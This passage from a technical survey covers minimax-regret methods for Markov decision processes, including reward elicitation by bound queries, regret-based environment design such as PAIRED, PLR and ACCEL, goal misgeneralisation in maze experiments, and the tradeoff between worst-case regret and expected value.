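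The adversary's extra freedom can only raise the computed regret, so the result is an upper bound. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge this overestimate for models whose uncertainties are linked. To reduce it, they make the adversary keep the same model for n steps at a time. A larger n brings the result closer to the true minimax regret, but the amount of computation grows very quickly.

They tested the method on a rescue mission with hidden obstacles, an underwater glider in uncertain currents and medical treatment of patients who respond differently. It generally did better than the other approximations, and results improved with n. An exact mixed-integer program for policies that depend only on the current state also did well, but it scaled badly and found no solutions to the medical problems within the 600-second time limit.

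Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that minimising regret remains NP-hard even if the transition uncertainties are independent. Even checking whether a given policy's largest regret stays below a limit is hard in this case, so an efficient exact method is unlikely.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact search for minimax-regret policies across a finite list of models, which may differ in their rewards as well as their transitions. The search considers only policies that don't randomise or use memory. With ten states and five actions, there are about ten million of these. The search divides them into groups by restricting which actions are allowed in each state, then calculates a lower limit on the regret of every policy in a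 group. If that limit is no lower than the regret of the best policy found so far, it discards the whole group. For single policies, its solutions were competitive with those of existing methods, and it proved its solutions optimal substantially more often.

Both groups also studied designers who prepare several policies instead of one. In an example from Engelen and colleagues, an actuator has an unknown amount of slip between 0 and 1. A single setting has a largest regret of 1/4, a choice of three settings reduces this to 1/16, and a choice of five reduces it to 1/64. Lutz and colleagues found that adding the second policy always brought the largest improvement and often reduced the regret almost to zero.

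These figures assume that the robot ends up with the best policy in the set. Lutz and colleagues suppose that an inspection reveals the environment before work begins, while Engelen and colleagues let the robot try out the policies as it works. Neither approach helps if the designer's objective is unknown, in which case the robot has to ask her.

### Choosing which reward to ask about

Regan and Boutilier use *bound queries*, which ask the designer whether the reward for one state and action is at least some number b. Her yes-or-no answer either raises the lower bound on that reward or reduces the upper bound.

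The owner doesn't have to think in numbers if the question is a *standard gamble*, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery. Suppose a step on the vegetables is worth 1 and the worst step the robot could take is worth −4. A fair coin toss between the two is worth −1.5 on average. If the owner prefers a guaranteed step on the flowers to this coin toss, the reward for that step is at least −1.5.

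The answers only need to show which policy is best. If the owner says that her flower penalty is at least 2, half of the original range is still possible, but the path is the best route for every penalty in that half, so the largest regret falls to zero. The aim is therefore to find questions that reduce regret, which are not always the ones that reduce uncertainty most.

The simpler of Regan and Boutilier's two rules, *halve the largest gap*, selects the reward with the largest gap Δ(s, a) between its upper and lower bounds. The query is whether the reward lies above the midpoint between those bounds, so either answer halves the gap. The selection doesn't depend on whether that reward affects any decision.

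The *current-solution* rule weights each gap by how often a relevant policy would collect the reward. Let **f** be the frequencies of the current minimax-regret policy and **g** those of the adversary's rival. The rule asks about the state and action with the largest value of

$$\max\{\,f(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a),\ g(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)\,\}$$

It also asks about the midpoint. A reward that neither policy ever collects has zero weight, because knowing it more precisely would not change the comparison between the two policies.

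Suppose the garden's owner is unsure about three rewards, and the adversary's rival crosses the bed:

| Reward for | Bounds | Gap | Rival's visitation frequency | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still on square E | −10 to 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing the flower bed | −4 to 0 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Staying on the vegetables | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Halving the largest gap leads to two questions about standing still on E, which no sensible policy would have the robot do. With the current-solution rule, the first question is about the vegetables because the robot collects their reward so often, even though that is the reward she knows most precisely.

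### Two tests with simulated designers

Regan and Boutilier first compared the rules on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions. They drew the true rewards at random and gave each of the 50 rewards in a problem its own random bounds. A program that knew the true rewards answered the questions. They combined each rule with both minimax-regret and maximin policies, which made four procedures.

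Minimax regret with the current-solution rule did best, reducing the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. At that point the robot had a provably optimal policy, although the bounds still had 67.8% of their original total width. Halving the largest gap left only 15.6% of the width but reduced the regret more slowly. Most of its questions were about rewards that made little difference.

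The current-solution rule generated no questions about most of the 1,000 rewards in the 20 problems, but up to eight questions about a few. Its policies were nearly optimal under the true rewards after fewer than 50 questions, well before they could be proved good. The remaining questions served mainly to rule out reward functions under which those policies would have done badly.

The maximin procedures had much higher regret under the true rewards than the minimax-regret procedure. More surprisingly, except at the very start, they also did worse on maximin's own criterion, a policy's lowest value under any feasible reward. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the minimax-regret procedure's questions, which were about the rewards that mattered most. The answers narrowed the feasible set for those rewards, which raised the worst-case value too.

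In their second test, a computing centre moves resources between two servers as demand changes. Each server has three levels of demand and there are three units of resource, which makes 90 states, 10 actions and 900 rewards. A server must run a heavy simulation to work out how useful an allocation would be, so the number of questions matters even though no person answers them.

With minimax regret and the current-solution rule, regret was close to zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four of the 900 rewards. On average, the questions concerned about 106 rewards, or 12%. With maximin policies and the same way of weighting gaps, the questions covered just over 68% of the rewards.

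Regan and Boutilier computed the regret in this test with the linear relaxation, in under three seconds each time. The relaxation can understate the largest regret, so it may have been higher than the near-zero values they computed. But the regret under the true rewards, which doesn't depend on the relaxation, was also close to zero.

The current-solution rule probably works so well because an optimal agent spends most of its time in a small part of its world. A designer whose robot must regularly visit every state would presumably have to answer more questions. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) later developed rules for rewards that are sums of separate parts, such as one part for each server.

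### Updating the list during the questions

Each answer shrinks the feasible reward set, and policies that were optimal only under the discarded reward functions become dominated. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier remove these policies from the list after each answer and replace them with new ones. This keeps the list short enough for fast calculation while making it a better approximation for the remaining reward functions.

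To choose new policies, they divide the reward functions into regions according to which listed policy is best. The list's error is largest at a corner of one of these regions, so the algorithm checks only the corners and adds the policy that is optimal at the one with the largest error. It also computes the largest remaining error ε at every stage, which their earlier method could not do. In random worlds with 128 states, ε fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies.

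They tested this on a model of a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. The system can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. A simulated caregiver has to say how to weigh finishing the task against delays and intrusive prompts, which involves 12 unknown numbers. The researchers limited the list to fewer than 5% of all the nondominated policies so that each regret calculation took at most a second. They also allowed ten seconds for updating the list while the system waited for each answer.

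With a fixed list, the guaranteed limit on regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at 18% of its initial level. The system found the optimal policy after about 60 questions with an updated list, and needed only about 12 to reduce the limit to 20%, compared with almost 35 for the fixed list.

### What real designers might answer

*An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) compares answers to bound queries with a more natural kind of answer, in which the user tells the agent the best action in a particular state. The experiments used both of Regan and Boutilier's rules to pick the state, with simulated users and random worlds of 20 to 50 states.

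Over ten rounds, bound queries were better at reducing the largest possible regret, while advice about actions was better at reducing the regret under the user's own reward function. Bound queries are therefore preferable if the user wants a guarantee that covers every reward function still possible, and advice about actions is preferable if she wants a policy that is likely to suit her soon.

Advice that the two rules selected one piece at a time helped little in one set of worlds, where each shortest route to the goal passed through exactly one state with an unknown reward. Benavent and Zanuttini think this is because the rules don't easily account for anything beyond the route the agent currently plans to take. The agent did much better when users gave all their advice at once and also named the outcome they hoped for from each action.

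These simulated users all answered without mistakes, but one wrong answer to a bound query can rule out the true reward. Suppose the owner's flower penalty is 1, but she says by mistake that it is at least 2. The robot discards every penalty below 2, including the true one, and concludes that the path is the best route. It reports a largest regret of zero and stops asking questions, so it never discovers the mistake. Its actual regret is 0.639.

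Inverse reward design tolerates mistakes better because it makes unlikely reward functions less probable instead of discarding them. Regan and Boutilier let the designer answer a bound query by saying she isn't sure, and the algorithm then constrains the reward only to be close to the number in the question. They left handling wrong answers to future work.

Bound queries also don't prevent people from confusing reward with value. If the owner rates square B highly because it leads to the vegetables, the robot takes her rating as evidence that she doesn't mind it trampling the flowers.

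Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to compare whole policies or sequences of actions, which would keep reward separate from value. Because whole policies are hard to judge and a long sequence may contain a lot of irrelevant detail, they propose short summaries that count the events that matter. For example, the owner would choose between a summer with 40 baskets of vegetables and ten trampled flowers and one with 35 baskets and no trampled flowers.

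## Training agents for the worst environment instead of the average one

Asking the garden's owner questions can settle how much she minds trampled flowers, but not what the next garden will look like. Suppose the firm now trusts its reward, but its robots must work in gardens whose fences, paths and beds vary in too many ways to list. The engineers train a neural network in simulated gardens and must decide which gardens to simulate.

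Researchers call each version of the environment a *level* and the discounted reward from one attempt at it the *return*. The standard method, *domain randomisation*, trains the agent to maximise its average return over levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. This is expected-reward maximisation, with uncertainty about the level instead of the reward function.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed an alternative. The designer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses levels to suit the agent's current abilities. They call this *unsupervised environment design*. An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return trains the agent for maximin, and one that picks the levels with the highest regret trains it for minimax regret. For example:

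| Simulated garden | Best possible return | Robot's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open path to the vegetables | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding path between fences | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Vegetables completely fenced off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin adversary picks the third garden, where the robot can learn nothing, while the regret-seeking adversary picks the second, where the robot has the most room to improve.

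### An adversary that builds mazes

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return in every level, which nobody knows before solving it. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second agent to estimate it. The algorithm trains three neural networks: the *protagonist*, which is the agent the designer wants, the *antagonist*, which attempts the same levels, and the *adversary*, which builds them. Each round has four steps:

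1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's highest return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

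In symbols, with τ for a single attempt and U for its return, the estimate is

$$\text{regret} \approx \max_{\tau^{A}} U(\tau^{A}) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^{P}}\big[U(\tau^{P})\big]$$

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.6 and 0.8 and the protagonist averages 0.1, the estimated regret is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Both agents score zero in an unsolvable maze, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. If reaching the goal faster earns more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist scores more in an easier maze. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

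The estimate depends on the antagonist, so if both agents fail in a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero however large the true regret is. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises PAIRED for estimating regret poorly when the antagonist gets no learning signal. It also notes that another method, FARR, takes a lot of computation because it trains a separate policy to solve each level.

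Dennis and colleagues tested agents in hand-designed mazes they had never seen. PAIRED agents solved the one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and the one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the maximin adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither. Domain randomisation scatters blocks at random, which rarely produces long corridors, so those agents had little practice with them.

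Dennis and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a minimax-regret policy succeeds in every solvable level. For example, suppose every success earns between 0.8 and 1, every failure earns between 0 and 0.1, and some policy succeeds in every solvable level. That policy's regret is never above 0.2. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it cannot be a minimax-regret policy. Neither domain randomisation nor maximin has this guarantee.

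Under a second theorem, the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together cannot increase the regret and the protagonist cannot reduce it. But training may never reach such an equilibrium, as Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their method, the adversary adjusts only the probability of each level in a fixed list. A bonus for spreading out the probabilities keeps the adversary from concentrating on a single level. They prove that training then converges to a point where neither side can gain from a small change, provided the adversary learns much faster than the agent. This is weaker than a full equilibrium, since a large change might still help. The method beat earlier ones in two of three test environments, although the tested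 version departs from the assumptions of the proof.

### Replaying the levels with the highest regret

Many later methods don't train an adversary. *Prioritised level replay*, or PLR, generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest estimates. It alternates between searching for new levels and training on stored ones. In the robust version, the agent learns only from the stored levels. Another method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels with high estimated regret.

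Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that replay methods have tended to outperform trained adversaries, which struggle to keep their levels varied. A trained adversary also has to place dozens of objects before it gets a single score, so it is hard to work out which of them affected the score.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

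Researchers first promoted these methods as ways to make agents more capable, but a capable agent can still do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, it may skilfully avoid obstacles on the way to the wrong place.

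*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the choice of training levels could prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. In the main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner whether or not the cheese is there.

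The *true goal* is the reward function that matches the designer's objective. A *proxy goal* is another reward function that leads to much the same optimal behaviour in most training levels but to very different behaviour in some others. It differs from a proxy reward because no one writes it down or gives it to the agent. The mouse's reward is correct throughout training, and "go to the corner" only describes how the mouse may come to behave.

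Abdel Sadek and colleagues then classify the levels:

- In a *non-distinguishing level*, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
- In a *C-distinguishing level*, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there, which earns it nothing.

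The constant C quantifies how bad the failure is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward.

### Two theorems

C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Training is never perfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it finds a policy within ε of the best possible score on whatever measure it optimises. V(π; Λ) is the average return of policy π on the true goal over a distribution of levels Λ, and G(π; Λ) is its average regret. The policy can see which level it is in.

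The first theorem is about training for the average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in use and satisfies both

$$V(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{use}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{use}}) - \beta C$$

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal in every level, losing nothing in non-distinguishing levels and more than C in distinguishing ones. Distinguishing levels make up only a share α of training, and the loss in any level is at most 1, so the average loss in training is at most α, which is within the permitted ε. In use, they make up a share β of the levels, so the average loss is more than βC.

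Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one in a thousand training mazes, but in nine out of ten mazes in use. With C = 0.9, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average in training but more than 0.81 in use. Training can therefore end with this mouse if it stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible.

The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy satisfies

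$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon$$

then

$$V(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{use}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{use}}) - \varepsilon$$

Since the policy can see the level, it can behave optimally on each one and so have zero regret on all of them. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore zero, and any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in use, whatever α, β and C are. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

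Conversely, if a policy is within ε of the best average return under every possible distribution of levels, its maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible. A designer who wants protection against every change in the distribution of levels therefore needs a minimax-regret policy, whatever method she uses to find it.

### Where the difference comes from

If the policy can see the level and every level has some chance of appearing in training, a policy that exactly maximises the average must do as well as possible in every level. Otherwise it could raise its average by improving in one level without changing its behaviour in the others. Such a policy also has zero regret, so the theorems don't show that maximising the average is the wrong aim.

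An agent with an average shortfall of ε can have all of it in the distinguishing levels, losing up to ε/α per level there. With ε = 0.01, that is at most 0.1 if one level in ten is distinguishing (α = 0.1). If one in a thousand is (α = 0.001), ε/α is 10, more than the largest possible loss of 1, so the agent could fail in all of them. By contrast, an agent with a maximum regret of 0.01 has at most that much regret in any level, however rare.

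The comparison probably favours minimax regret because it uses the same ε for both aims. Getting within 0.01 of the best average may be fairly easy, while keeping regret below 0.01 in every maze may be very hard. The first theorem also shows that a bad policy can pass, but it doesn't show that training is likely to find one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the training process can produce the rare levels and that the reward is correct in them. If a simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, the adversary cannot choose a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. If the designer's reward is wrong in unusual mazes, the adversary will choose those mazes and the agent will learn to follow the wrong reward there. Both assumptions fail in Lavaland, where the designer never thought about lava. Unlike regret-based training, inverse reward design allows for a reward that may be wrong in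 unfamiliar places.

### Mice, cheese and chests

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid:

- *Cheese in the Corner* is the example above.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

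They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels. They estimated the best possible return for the regret-based methods in two ways. The practical estimate was the highest return any attempt at a level had achieved. The other came from a program that solved each maze exactly, which would rarely be possible outside a toy world.

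| Training method | Best possible return | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Not needed | Required about 10% distinguishing levels in Corner and Keys, and about 1% in Dish |
| Robust PLR | Estimated | Succeeded with 1% in Corner; generally the least robust regret-based method |
| Robust PLR | Exact | Succeeded with 1% in Corner |
| ACCEL | Estimated | Succeeded with 1% in Corner; did worse than domain randomisation in Keys |
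| ACCEL | Exact | Robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to 0.001% |

The agents that failed had learned to pursue the wrong goal competently. Those trained with domain randomisation did well in ordinary mazes, and in distinguishing mazes they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. The regret-based methods had an advantage because, in most conditions, they trained agents on distinguishing mazes far more often than those mazes came up at random.

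ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests because it estimated regret poorly, and the problem disappeared when it was given exact regret. When chests are scarce, a mouse is unlikely to open them all quickly by chance, so the highest recorded return is too low, which makes the estimated regret too low. ACCEL therefore passes over the levels the agent needs to train on. Its edits probably made this worse by filling the store with variants of the wrong levels.

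In the main experiments, the regret-based methods also needed the random generator to produce some of the rare distinguishing levels. Robust PLR can replay only levels it has already drawn, and ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese. When the researchers allowed edits that could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, ACCEL learned the true goal even though the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

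Training longer with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for using regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. With fewer distinguishing levels, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Regret-based runs in the two cheese worlds took about 80 minutes instead of 40 because they had to evaluate extra levels, but this increase is small compared with a sevenfold increase in training.

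The thresholds depend on details of the set-up, so a designer can't use 10% as a general rule. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately encouraged the wrong goal by marking the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's only once. When the input marked both once, every method was fairly robust, including domain randomisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that in CoinRun, a platform game from the 2022 study, 2% distinguishing levels had been enough for domain randomisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates more broadly whether the training pipeline predicts how an agent will behave, using over 100 pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

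Maximin training did worst. The adversary filled its store with unsolvable mazes. In most conditions of Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random mazes. The resulting agents performed poorly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

### When the worst regret cannot fall any further

The second theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that regret-based training can get stuck without this assumption. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and missing it earns −1. The best policy for each maze earns 1, but an agent that cannot tell the mazes apart can do no better in the worst case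 than guess, which earns 0 on average. Its regret is therefore 1 in both mazes, and more training cannot reduce it.

Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent can see what it needs to and success earns at most 0.9. Regret in these mazes never exceeds 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes. The agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, yet it already satisfies minimax regret because its largest regret is as small as possible. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

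A game with 64 levers, one of which is correct, demonstrates the problem. In some levels the agent is told which lever is correct, and in others it has to guess for ten times the stakes. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained its agent almost entirely on the guessing levels. The agent still chose more or less at random when it was told the correct lever.

The remedy is to solve the problem in stages. Once the agent has reached the smallest maximum regret, the method fixes its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary has chosen. The adversary then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the agent may change its behaviour only in situations where it isn't already fixed. Each stage preserves the original guarantee and can only lower the worst regret in the remaining levels. In the lever game, agents trained this way always chose correctly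 when the answer was visible. In a simulated walking task with a similar trap, a four-legged robot scored 257 on average, compared with −50 under robust PLR.

The algorithm has to determine whether a given sequence of observations could also have occurred in an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could compute this in their small worlds, but it may be impractical elsewhere. They also acknowledge that they designed their tests to cause stagnation, and that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well in every level. Another is that the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate for the adversary to consistently choose the levels with the highest true regret.

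Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended their second theorem to agents that cannot see the level. The guaranteed shortfall grows from ε to ε plus the *irreducible regret gap*:

$$g = \min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;-\; \min_{\pi} G(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{use}})$$

The first term is the smallest maximum regret over all distributions, and the second is the smallest regret possible in use. If the possible levels include T-mazes but the agent meets only solvable ordinary mazes in use, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. No ordinary maze is worth more than 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing. A few levels that require guessing can remove the protection on all other levels, unless the designer excludes those levels or trains in stages.

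### What regret estimates measure

Most replay methods estimate regret in one of two ways. *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the return predicted by the agent's value network from the highest return achieved so far in a level, and averages the difference over the steps of an attempt. *Positive value loss* averages only the moments when the agent does better than the network predicted. Mead and colleagues observe that the second estimate seems a poor match for regret, since agents usually do worse than expected on hard levels.

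Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both estimates on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser sensor. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although regret should fall as success rises. Positive value loss was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often got high scores. The agents were therefore spending much of their training on levels they could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value network is at fault, because returns are hard to predict when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

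The result is stronger evidence against the regret estimates than against minimax regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with something close to true regret, the agents did very well, but this version used only levels known to be solvable. It did badly without that restriction, because an unsolvable level looks the same as one the agent hasn't yet learned to solve.

Their practical alternative is *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. To test for rare failures, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels, picked the ones where each agent did worst, and ran that agent on them again. In the laser-sensor world, all the methods had similar average success, but agents trained using learnability did clearly better on their worst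 levels.

Several later methods also move away from regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability. *PACE* (2026) argues that maximising regret tends to select levels beyond the agent's current ability, and instead scores a level by how much training on it changes the agent's parameters. Others still use regret but try to estimate it better. *TRACED* (2025), for example, takes the environment's transitions into account.

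The estimate from Mead and colleagues also belongs to this second group. It compares the highest value the value network gave to any point in an attempt with how the attempt turned out. If the agent was once in a position worth 0.8 but finished with 0.1, it could probably have done much better. They tested the estimate in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only way to the goal. When the test mazes required the key, PLR did extremely badly with either of the older estimates, and training for learnability also did poorly. PLR with the new estimate was the best of the replay methods.

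Replay became less effective as the training mazes grew from 13 squares across to 17 and 21, because random generation rarely produced a large maze that required the key. Mead and colleagues therefore returned to a trained adversary, which builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. The adversary gets feedback throughout the attempt, which helps identify the additions that caused trouble. This method did best in all the key-and-door tests, with the largest advantage in the bigger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

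Learnability and the new estimate may not solve the problem of the mouse and the cheese. A mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so its success rate and the maze's learnability are both 0, although its regret is close to 1. Mead and colleagues' estimate also assigns zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting time on impossible ones. Training based on either measure would therefore skip the mazes that could correct the mouse, unless it occasionally reached the cheese by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list training for learnability among the approaches that nobody had yet tested against goal misgeneralisation.

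## What protection against the worst case costs in average performance

Protecting a robot against its worst case usually lowers its average score. One inequality limits how much expected value a minimax-regret policy can lose, and another limits the worst-case regret of a policy chosen for its expected value. Both hold whether the unknown is the reward function or the environment.

### Two bounds

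Suppose possibility i has probability pᵢ. Let Vᵢ(π) be the value of policy π if i is true, and Vᵢ\* the best value any policy could achieve. If the minimax-regret policy π_R has a maximum regret of δ, then Vᵢ(π_R) ≥ Vᵢ\* − δ for every i. Averaging over the possibilities gives

$$\sum_i p_i V_i(\pi_R) \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i V_i^{*} - \delta \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\sum_i p_i V_i(\pi) - \delta$$

The last step holds because no single policy can do better on average than using the best policy for each case. So the minimax-regret policy loses at most δ in expected value, whatever the prior.

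For the other bound, let ρ be the average regret of the expected-value policy π_E. This is a sum of terms pᵢ × regretᵢ, none of them negative, so no term can exceed ρ. Hence

$$\max_i\, \text{regret}_i(\pi_E) \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{\min_i p_i}$$

The earlier table of three policies shows how close these limits come to the actual losses. P is worth 10 under r₁ and 0 under r₂, Q is worth 7 and 4, and S is worth 5 under both. If r₁ has probability 0.8, maximizing expected value selects P, which averages 8 and has an average regret of 1. The bound on its worst regret is 1/0.2 = 5, which it reaches under r₂. The minimax-regret policy, which follows P with probability 2/7 and Q otherwise, averages (2/7 × 8) + (5/7 × 6.4) = 6.86. This is 1.14 less than P's average, about half the loss of 2.14 that the bound allows.

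*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) gives an identity that explains the difference. A policy's expected regret under a prior equals the expected regret of the best policy for that prior, plus the expected value lost by not using that best policy. Here the best policy, P, has an expected regret of 1 and the mixture has 2.14, so the mixture loses 2.14 − 1 = 1.14 in expected value.

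The loss depends heavily on the prior:

| Probability of r₁ | Best policy | Its expected value | Minimax-regret policy | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 5 | 2.86 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | Q | 5.5 | 5.36 | 0.14 |
| 4/7 | P or Q | 5.71 | 5.71 | 0 |
| 0.8 | P | 8 | 6.86 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | P | 9.9 | 7.81 | 2.09 |
| 1 | P | 10 | 7.86 | 2.14 |

Protecting against the worst case does not reduce average performance at the least favourable prior, 4/7, but reduces it by the full 2.14 if the designer is certain of the environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a policy's largest loss over all priors equals its maximum regret, provided the priors include certainty about each environment. Tightening the first bound therefore requires some knowledge of the prior.

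The other bound allows a policy with low average regret to have high regret in an unlikely case. If the probability of r₁ rises to 0.99, P's average regret falls to 0.05, but its regret under r₂ is still 5. Similarly, the mouse that always ran to the corner passed its training because the mazes where this failed were rare. When there is a continuous range of possibilities, each has probability zero, so the bound works only for groups of them, such as the mouse's rare mazes.

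### The price of each unit of regret

The designer can also mix the two policies. If the robot follows P with probability p ≥ 2/7 and Q otherwise, its maximum regret is M = 1 + 4p and its expected value is 6.4 + 1.6p. In terms of M, the expected value is 6 + 0.4M.

| Probability of following P | Maximum regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2/7 | 2.14 | 6.86 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 7.6 |
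| 1 | 5 | 8 |

Each extra unit of maximum regret adds 0.4 to expected value, and mixing in S never improves that rate. Q alone also has a maximum regret of 3 but averages 6.4, so the even mixture looks clearly better. As before, an owner with only one robot may still prefer Q. Without the coin, moving from Q to P raises expected value by 1.6 and maximum regret by 2, a gain of 0.8 per unit of regret.

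Suppose the designer gives expected value a weight of λ and maximum regret a weight of 1 − λ, and maximises

$$\lambda \cdot \text{expected value} \;-\; (1-\lambda)\cdot M$$

Raising M by one unit adds 0.4λ and subtracts 1 − λ, and these amounts are equal when λ = 5/7. She chooses P if λ is higher than that and the minimax-regret mixture if it is lower. Because the frontier is a straight line here, no weight makes a point in the middle the unique best choice. If she wants a point in the middle, she does better to cap maximum regret, at 3 for example, and maximise expected value within that limit.

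The tradeoff between regret and expected value also depends on the prior. When the probability q of r₁ is at least 4/7, accepting one more unit of worst-case regret raises expected value by (7q − 4)/4. This gain is 0.05 at q = 0.6 and 0.73 at q = 0.99, so a designer who is barely convinced of r₁ gives up very little expected value by protecting herself against the worst case.

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, computed a whole frontier of this kind for decision processes with uncertain rewards. They traded performance under a best guess of the rewards against the lowest value under any feasible rewards, so their worst-case criterion is maximin, not minimax regret. Their algorithm solves a linear program for one weighting of the two criteria, then varies the weight and moves to a neighbouring corner of the polytope whenever that corner becomes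 better. The designer can see every efficient compromise before picking one, so she doesn't have to guess a weight.

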